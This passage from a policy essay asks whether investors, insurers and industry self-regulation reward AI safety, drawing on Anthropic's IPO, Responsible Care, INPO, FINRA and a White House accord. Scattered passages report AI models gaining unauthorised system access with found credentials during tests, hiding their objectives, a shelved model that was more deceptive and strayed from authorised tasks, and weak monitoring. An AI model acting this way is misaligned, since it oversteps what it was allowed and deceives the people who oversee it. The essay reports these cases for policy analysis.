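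Consumers reacted the other way. On the day after Trump's order, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on the previous day. This is the best evidence that some customers reward restraint that benefits other people, since the limits didn't improve the chatbot on their own phones.

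But the dispute also brought Anthropic widespread news coverage, and some people may have downloaded the app to protest against Trump or OpenAI. Free downloads bring in no money by themselves. Subscriptions, the part of Anthropic's business closest to these users, supplied about a fifth of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 69,800 words of its prospectus to risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's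 personal information.

Some of the warnings are about Anthropic's safety work. The company admits that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already bypassed them, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. Claude now does part of the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Nolan adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic also warns of a political backlash against its stance on safety.

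Shareholders also learned that profit would not always come first. Anthropic must weigh their returns against a public purpose, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust already picks most of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't force the company to take more or less risk, though they can sell their shares if they dislike its choices.

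Mowshowitz doubts that the document prepares investors for real sacrifices. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. Its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it says it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

Chakravorti, a business professor at Tufts University, makes a different objection in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). The prospectus covers unemployment, rogue agents and catastrophe only as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else. The law requires a prospectus for investors' benefit, so it is the wrong place to look for a full account of that harm. But the objection does show a limit on what investors can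 do for safety. They have a financial reason to care about a stranger's loss only if the company bears some of it, for instance through a lawsuit.

### How a catastrophe should affect a share price

Selfish shareholders still have reason to fear a disaster that would destroy the company. A simple formula for the value of a business that grows steadily is

value = yearly profit / (r − g + p)

Here r is the return investors demand, g is the growth rate, and p is the yearly chance that the business is wiped out. With r at 10%, g at 5% and p at zero, the business is worth 20 times its yearly profit. Raising p to 1% lowers its value by a sixth, to 16.7 times yearly profit.

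A developer can capture only part of that reward, because much of the risk comes from other companies. Suppose the 1% is the chance of an industry-wide catastrophe to which five developers contribute equally. If one developer halves its own contribution, the total falls to 0.9% and its value rises by only 1.7%. Its four rivals gain just as much without doing anything, which is free-riding again. The formula also stops working for the worst outcomes. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but if that happened, investors would gain nothing from having avoided Anthropic's shares.

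### The share offering

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

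Investors still bought shares in Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest on record, with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83, or about $81 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below $83 within a week but had risen to roughly $120 by December 4.

The statement is a poor test of whether investors care about safety. Large investors normally decide how much to order over several days before an offering, and the critics relied mainly on facts that were already public. Without the statement, the first-day price might have been higher, lower or the same. The later price swings came during a turbulent period for all technology shares.

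The longer record also gives little sign that investors reward safety. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Substack, compares Anthropic's valuation with its grades from SaferAI, an independent group that rates how AI developers manage risk. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, because the company had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. The valuation kept rising throughout. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic was worth $183 billion in September 2025, while its promise to pause was still in force, and $380 billion when it dropped the promise. The article states explicitly that it is not claiming one caused the other.

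Revenue growth is enough to explain the rise in Anthropic's value. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its value rose about eightfold between September 2025 and the offering. Investors paid about 33 times annualized revenue in 2025 and about 22 times in 2026. They usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, so the lower multiple isn't evidence that they penalized Anthropic for weaker promises. Any such penalty appears to have been too small to matter beside the growth.

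### What incidents do to share prices

An event study could in principle isolate a single incident's effect on a share price. The best-known fall after an AI mistake came on February 8, 2023, when shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by almost 8%, erasing about $100 billion in market value. Google had published an advertisement in which its chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system.

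Google's market value fell by $100 billion after its chatbot gave a wrong answer about astronomy, more than the mistake could have cost it in lost sales. Microsoft had presented a rival search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, and investors were wondering whether Google would lose its main business. They probably took the mistake as a sign that Google was behind, which would make the fall a penalty for poor quality.

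Research on cyberattacks offers a larger sample of similar accidents. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examined attacks on American listed companies between 2005 and 2017. When attackers took customers' personal financial information, the company's shares lost around 1% more than expected over three days. Other attacks had no clear effect. Investors seem to have penalised companies for the attacks that customers would mind most.

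A 1% fall in market value would be a serious deterrent for a company as valuable as Anthropic. At a market value of $2.2 trillion, the loss would be $22 billion. In the earlier worked example, an early release became unprofitable if an incident would cost the company more than $16 billion on top of its share of the cost of new rules, so a loss of this size would be enough. However, cyberattacks often hurt the victim company's own customers, and investors may care less when a company's AI agent breaks into somebody else's system.

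Measuring how safety incidents affect AI developers' share prices will take years. Suppose Anthropic's share price normally moves by about 5% a day for reasons unrelated to safety. A 1% effect would be too small to detect from a single incident. Averaging over n incidents reduces the random variation to 5%/√n, so a researcher would need about 100 incidents to bring it down to 0.5%, half the size of the effect. Measuring price changes over three days instead of one raises the number to about 300.

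### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a more direct interest in telling careful companies from careless ones, because they pay for the accidents. Some now sell cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla, working through insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that cover costly errors by a company's chatbot. Armilla tests the model first, and the policy pays if the model's performance later falls well below its initial level.

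Insurance against an AI model's errors can reward safety much as car insurance rewards good drivers. The errors are frequent enough for insurers to count, so a business with a more accurate model should pay less. But this insurance covers harm that customers would notice anyway.

Other insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of business policy that would apply to almost any use of AI. An exclusion gives a careful company no advantage, because its AI risks go uninsured just as a reckless competitor's do.

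Insurers fear AI partly because one faulty model can fail for thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The expected cost is $100 million, or $10,000 a policy. If the failures are independent, there will almost always be fewer than 130 claims, so the insurer needs only about $30 million in reserve beyond the expected cost.

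Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and it fails for all of them or for none. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. If keeping that much money available costs 8% a year, the insurer has to charge about $90,000 a policy instead of a little over $10,000. Most of the premium pays for the reserve, and many businesses would rather go without cover.

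Developers have trouble buying enough insurance for themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. Anthropic warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also questions whether insurers have the expertise. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*).

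Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of the $1.5 billion it owed in a copyright settlement over pirated books, leaving the company to cover the rest. The company's cost of insuring its directors and senior managers against lawsuits is also rising. Insurers may be charging for the dangers of AI, but the increase is weak evidence of this because companies normally pay more for this cover when they go public.

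Sellers also reports that Anthropic has promised some customers "uncapped indemnities", which require it to pay for certain losses even if they far exceed the value of the contract. This gives Anthropic a stronger reason to prevent those losses, and it suggests that businesses will bargain hard for protection. But a buyer who has been promised full compensation has less reason to check whether the model is safe. The promise also covers only the parties to the contract, so other people harmed by the model can't rely on it.

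### Why an uninsurable loss weakens the reward for care

A company can see from its insurance premium what its risks cost before anything goes wrong. If a precaution lowers the premium by more than it costs, the company has an immediate reason to take it. This incentive stops working when the possible loss is much larger than the amount the policy would cover.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an accident would do $5 trillion of damage and a precaution cuts the yearly chance of it from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution is worth 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion a year, to society. An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million saves only 0.1% of that sum, so it can offer a discount of $300,000. A developer that looked only at its premium would reject the precaution if it cost $1 million.

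Shareholders have more at stake than the insurer. If the accident destroyed a developer worth $2.2 trillion, they would lose all of that, so the precaution is worth $2.2 billion a year to them. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth, and the other $2.8 trillion of damage would fall on the victims or on taxpayers. A perfectly informed, selfish developer would therefore pay up to about $2.2 billion a year for a precaution worth $5 billion. A startup worth $50 million would pay up to about $50,000 for it, plus whatever discount its insurer offered.

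Even the $2.2 billion depends on the developer's own estimate. Nobody bills the company for it, and managers who want to release a model can persuade themselves that the risk is lower. An insurer with enough money at stake would make its own estimate and charge accordingly. Trout's compulsory mutual would put more of the industry's money at stake, but no pool of AI companies could cover $5 trillion. For losses above the pool's limit, its members would again have to rely on their own judgement of how dangerous their models are.

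## Whether self-regulation changes conduct and holds off laws

Where insurers and shareholders can't put a price on the worst risks, companies in an industry can still set rules for one another. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have all tried this. Their schemes may or may not have made members behave better. Even a scheme that doesn't change conduct can protect its members' business by calming investors or delaying a law.

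There is a limit to what a voluntary scheme can demand. A company will stay in only while

value of membership ≥ fees + cost of the precautions that membership requires

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety badge is worth $5 million a year to a dirty chemical company and $1 million to a clean one, which has less to hide, and that membership fees are $2 million. If nobody checks on members, only the dirty company joins, so the badge marks the worse companies. If inspectors make the dirty company spend $2 million on cleaning up, it still joins and pollution falls, but if they demand $4 million, it leaves. The scheme can't require more than $3 million of precautions unless something makes membership worth more.

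### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the end of the decade the American chemical industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members signed a set of principles and adopted codes on subjects including pollution, plant safety and transport. For more than ten years the association did not require outside certification, and members mostly reported on themselves.

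King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Using the government's toxic-release figures, they compared emissions from about 3,600 facilities, owned by 1,500 companies, with the emissions expected for each facility's size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sector, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without explicit penalties is hard to protect from opportunists, who want the reputation of membership without doing the work.

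Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies chose whether to join and those that did may have had harder problems to fix. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The result depends on how well the statistical correction worked, but it is in the same direction as the earlier study's, and neither study supports the idea that the programme cut pollution.

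By contrast, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants. A company that wants to avoid a backlash would behave this way, because an explosion makes the news and reminds people of Bhopal, while a slow leak of solvent is mostly just recorded in statistics.

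In an event study, Barnett and King measured how other chemical companies' share prices reacted when one company had an accident. These companies' losses grew after Bhopal and shrank after the industry created Responsible Care. The programme appears to have protected members' share prices even though their plants polluted more than comparable plants outside it. But if accidents were also becoming rarer, investors had some reason to worry less.

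Other changes could also explain this, though. The government first published data on companies' toxic releases in 1989, around the time the programme began. Investors who could look up each company's record had less need to blame the whole industry for one accident. Memories of Bhopal were also fading. An event study that compares the years before and after the programme can't easily separate the programme's effect from these other causes.

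Responsible Care didn't prevent new regulation. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make chemical plants plan for accidents and to create a federal board to investigate them. The industry had more success delaying regulation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when people began to worry that terrorists would blow up chemical plants. The association added a security code to Responsible Care in 2002. That summer a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill to regulate plant security, but the full Senate never voted on it, and Congress didn't give the government that power until 2006. The industry also lobbied hard against the bill, so the code accounts for only part of the four-year delay.

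### Nuclear inspections

The accident at Three Mile Island led American nuclear operators to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives, whose opinion matters most to a plant's managers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes an annual meeting where the chief executives hear how their plants compare with everyone else's. A chief executive whose plant has a bad grade sits among rivals who know that an accident at that plant could close theirs.

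The operators' mutual insurer covers only INPO members and considers their INPO grades when setting premiums, so a poor grade can cost an operator money as well as embarrass it. An operator that left INPO would therefore lose both its standing and this insurance.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed until the government stepped in. INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and the top managers left. Rees treats the regulator as essential to the scheme, because executives took INPO's warnings more seriously when they knew the regulator might act next.

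American reactors became much more reliable over this period. They produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became rare. INPO was not the only cause, since the Commission had tightened its own rules and owners had a strong financial motive to keep expensive plants running. Both INPO and the Commission also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

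INPO did take the place of a rule on one subject, the training of plant staff, for eight years. In 1982 Congress told the Commission to issue requirements for it, but in 1985 the Commission adopted a policy of relying on INPO's accreditation of training courses instead. A federal court decided in 1990 that this didn't satisfy the statute. The Commission issued a binding rule in 1993, but wrote it so that plants with INPO accreditation would generally meet it with the training they already had.

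AI developers would find parts of this hard to copy. Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served separate territories, so an operator lost no customers by helping a neighbour run a safer plant. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses, and an inspector from one visiting the other would learn trade secrets worth billions.

### FINRA and the law behind it

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the usual model for an AI self-regulation scheme because private companies pay for it and help to run it. It writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines their books, and can fine, suspend or bar them. It took its present form in 2007, but its predecessor was set up under a 1938 statute.

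Its power comes from that statute and later ones. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to be a member, so expulsion normally forces it to close. In the formula above, membership is worth the firm's entire business, so FINRA can demand correspondingly expensive precautions. Members can't quietly weaken the rules, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, has to approve most changes. The Commission also hears appeals against FINRA's punishments. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Commission when the system began, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

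In a typical recent year, FINRA has imposed tens of millions of dollars in fines and barred a couple of hundred people. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used its public records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* and found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry again within a year. These figures are better evidence of FINRA's limits than of its overall effect, because nobody can observe how brokers would have behaved without it.

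FINRA is an odd example of an industry avoiding the law, since it is largely a creation of the law. Brokers did avoid having a federal agency do all of the inspecting.

### What AI companies did about their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to test models before release, look for security flaws and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

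In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani broke the commitments into specific actions and scored all sixteen companies, giving points only where they found public evidence that a company had taken an action. The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

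A score of zero doesn't prove that a company leaves its models unprotected, because the scoring counts only what companies disclose, and they have good reasons not to describe their security measures in public. The scores also can't separate what a company did because of its promise from what it would have done anyway. They do show that more than a year after signing, outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its promise, and that no penalty followed.

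Safety frameworks have received lower marks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would accept or specified which capabilities would make it stop development. Each company could have raised its score to 52% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

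These grades are for documents, some of which the companies have since rewritten. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter control of AI, grades the companies' conduct as well. In its December 2025 index, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over highly advanced AI. The institute has a cause to promote, but SaferAI also found large gaps using a separate method.

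In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that deals with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

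METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's review is a point in favour of voluntary openness, since Anthropic let in a critic who then published an unflattering verdict. But such openness lacks enforceable consequences. A nuclear plant with a bad grade pays more for insurance and may get a visit from the regulator. METR could impose neither on Anthropic, which went public a month later.

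### Models that companies held back

The strongest evidence that AI companies sometimes restrain themselves is that they have delayed products they could have sold. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The next day Altman told CNBC that pacing OpenAI's progress "includes sometimes not training a model", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

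OpenAI was also protecting its customers. A deceptive agent that wanders off its task is a bad product, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. Commercial caution would therefore explain the decision about as well as concern for the public would. The company also shelved the model at the height of a public scare about AI, one day before its president went to the White House. A company would behave this way if it feared new laws, and the decision is perhaps the clearest example in the AI industry of the business argument for restraint at work. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which motive decided it.

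OpenAI's leaked figures give a rough ceiling on the cost. By the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $12.5 billion below the company's expectations. If that gap opened steadily over the previous two months, OpenAI earned around $1 billion less than planned. The missing model is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because customers were also disappointed with GPT-6.2 Astra once it came out, and rivals were releasing models quickly.

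Anthropic has held models back more than once. In the spring of 2026 it kept Mythos Preview from the general public, but any revenue it lost by doing so can't be seen in its fast-growing sales. It was also short of computing capacity, so it might not have been able to serve many more customers anyway.

In November Anthropic postponed a release, and its shares rose on the news. It also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. If this delays the model's arrival by six weeks, Anthropic would postpone about $1.6 billion of sales and lose about $390 million, less than 1% of a year's revenue, based on the assumptions used earlier for a 60- to 90-day delay.

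Both companies have given up some revenue, probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars, though no law required it. These sums are small next to their computing bills, and the delays all lasted weeks or a few months. The harder case is a promise that could make a company lose its place at the frontier. The only well-documented one is Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped in February before it ever had to pause.

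### The standards body

In September 2026 the companies made their strongest effort to show that they could govern themselves. Hassabis had already called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. On September 12 Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Three days later OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

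Smaller rivals were suspicious from the start. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them. The clothing companies that refused to join an alliance against sweatshops in the 1990s had a similar worry.

By late September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a target date of the end of the year or early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what the authority could do to a member that broke the rules.

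The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they planned a body of their own. The plan keeps FINRA's structure but lacks what makes FINRA work, because a developer that left the new authority could go on selling its models the next day. Without a government agency to approve its rules, the authority would also have a weaker answer to Gomez and to anyone who sued it under competition law.

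The companies are not entirely to blame for this. They asked for a stronger body than the one they are now planning, and the administration didn't provide it. But they could still write penalties into a private contract. For instance, each member could deposit several billion dollars and lose it after a serious breach. This would be a real commitment device if competition law allowed it.

### The accord and the bill

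On September 29 the heads of the largest AI companies had lunch with President Trump at the White House. Afterwards Trump announced an accord he had signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

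Each company agreed to take four steps:

1. Put "robust internal controls" in place.
2. Have an internal team monitor the safety of its models.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up a committee of its board to examine what the internal and external reviewers report.

The accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and when reporters asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord doesn't name the auditors. According to NPR's report, the companies had already adopted or promised some of the steps.

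Trump also briefly made the business case for restraint. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He added that the companies would police each other. The nuclear operators do that by inspecting one another's plants, but nothing in the four steps would let Google, for example, inspect OpenAI.

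Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had asked the Senate to pass a stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident imminently threatened national security.

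Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that a federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress shouldn't legislate in haste. He said he was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

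The order of events doesn't support the conclusion that the accord stopped the bill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, had reported that morning, before the lunch, that negotiations were stuck. Two weeks earlier, a request for unanimous consent on Republican John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill had also failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). None of the objections that Roll Call attributes to Cruz concerned the accord. A single senator can block unanimous consent, so the failure of Warner's request is also weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

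The accord probably mattered more in the House, where it gave Speaker Mike Johnson, who already didn't want to legislate, a reason to give for not doing so. Outside the White House, he praised the industry's "statement of principles", described no bill, and promised only that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel".

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who supported Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing for the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of shareholders' profit. He also told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, which implied that the bill could otherwise wait.

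### What has followed

For two months the accord had no dates attached to it. On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
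| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Accessing systems in unexpected ways is a fair description of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in the summer. The incidents haven't produced a statute, but in this sense they have already changed what the companies say they will do.

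None of the deadlines had arrived by the first week of December, so there are no results to judge yet. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor would check, which is a little odd. The pledges are still voluntary, each company sets its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord looks closest to the early version of Responsible Care when its terms are set beside those of the older schemes.

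| Scheme | Who checks | What a bad result can cost a member |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before outside certification | Mostly the member itself | Almost nothing |
| INPO | Inspectors, including rivals' staff | Standing among peers, higher premiums, attention from the regulator |
| FINRA | FINRA's own examiners, under a federal agency | Fines, suspension, loss of the whole business |
| White House accord | The member's own team and an auditor it hires | Nothing specified |

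External auditors are an improvement on the chemical industry's first attempt at self-regulation, which had none. Their value depends partly on who chooses them, because a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. It also depends on what the auditors can see and whether anyone else reads their findings.

The accord may have more force than its text suggests, because the government has shown what it can do to a company it is unhappy with. In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline in three days, and the Pentagon's dispute with the company is still in court. Executives may reasonably think that ignoring a promise to this president would hurt their companies. But Douglas's threat of government action worked because brokers knew roughly what would trigger it. An AI developer can't be sure whether a poor safety audit would bring trouble, or whether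 a quarrel about something else would. Trump also promised on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology.

### Replacing a law or preparing one

Governments have often written voluntary schemes into law. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said the commitments would apply until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Three months later, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government. The commitments remained in place after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

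In the states, by contrast, voluntary frameworks made legislation easier. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to have one. California's legislators therefore didn't have to invent the idea when they wrote SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The largest companies couldn't easily argue that this was unworkable, because they were already doing it. The law bound xAI and Meta as well as the companies that had volunteered first.

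Something similar may happen with audits. Illinois will require large developers to pay for an annual audit from 2028. If the six companies hire auditors this winter, legislators elsewhere will have a year or more of experience to draw on, including what an audit costs. According to the accord, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

Companies still benefit when a law is based on their own scheme, because they have already shaped its requirements. The nuclear training rule followed INPO's courses, and SB 53 lets developers decide most of what a framework contains. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, an industry restrains itself just enough to prevent a stronger law. In AI, voluntary restraint seems to have led to weaker legal requirements rather than no law. Without a voluntary practice to copy, legislators might have written a stricter law or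 none at all. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

The accord hasn't ended the pressure for a federal law. In December, members of Congress were still proposing bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, which goes further than anything in the four steps. If the bills fail, disagreement over state laws, fear of losing to China, and a president who doesn't want restrictions are more likely reasons than the accord. All three existed before September 29.

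Writing a voluntary promise into law doesn't necessarily make it firm. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause almost two months after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a developer to follow its framework but lets it change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
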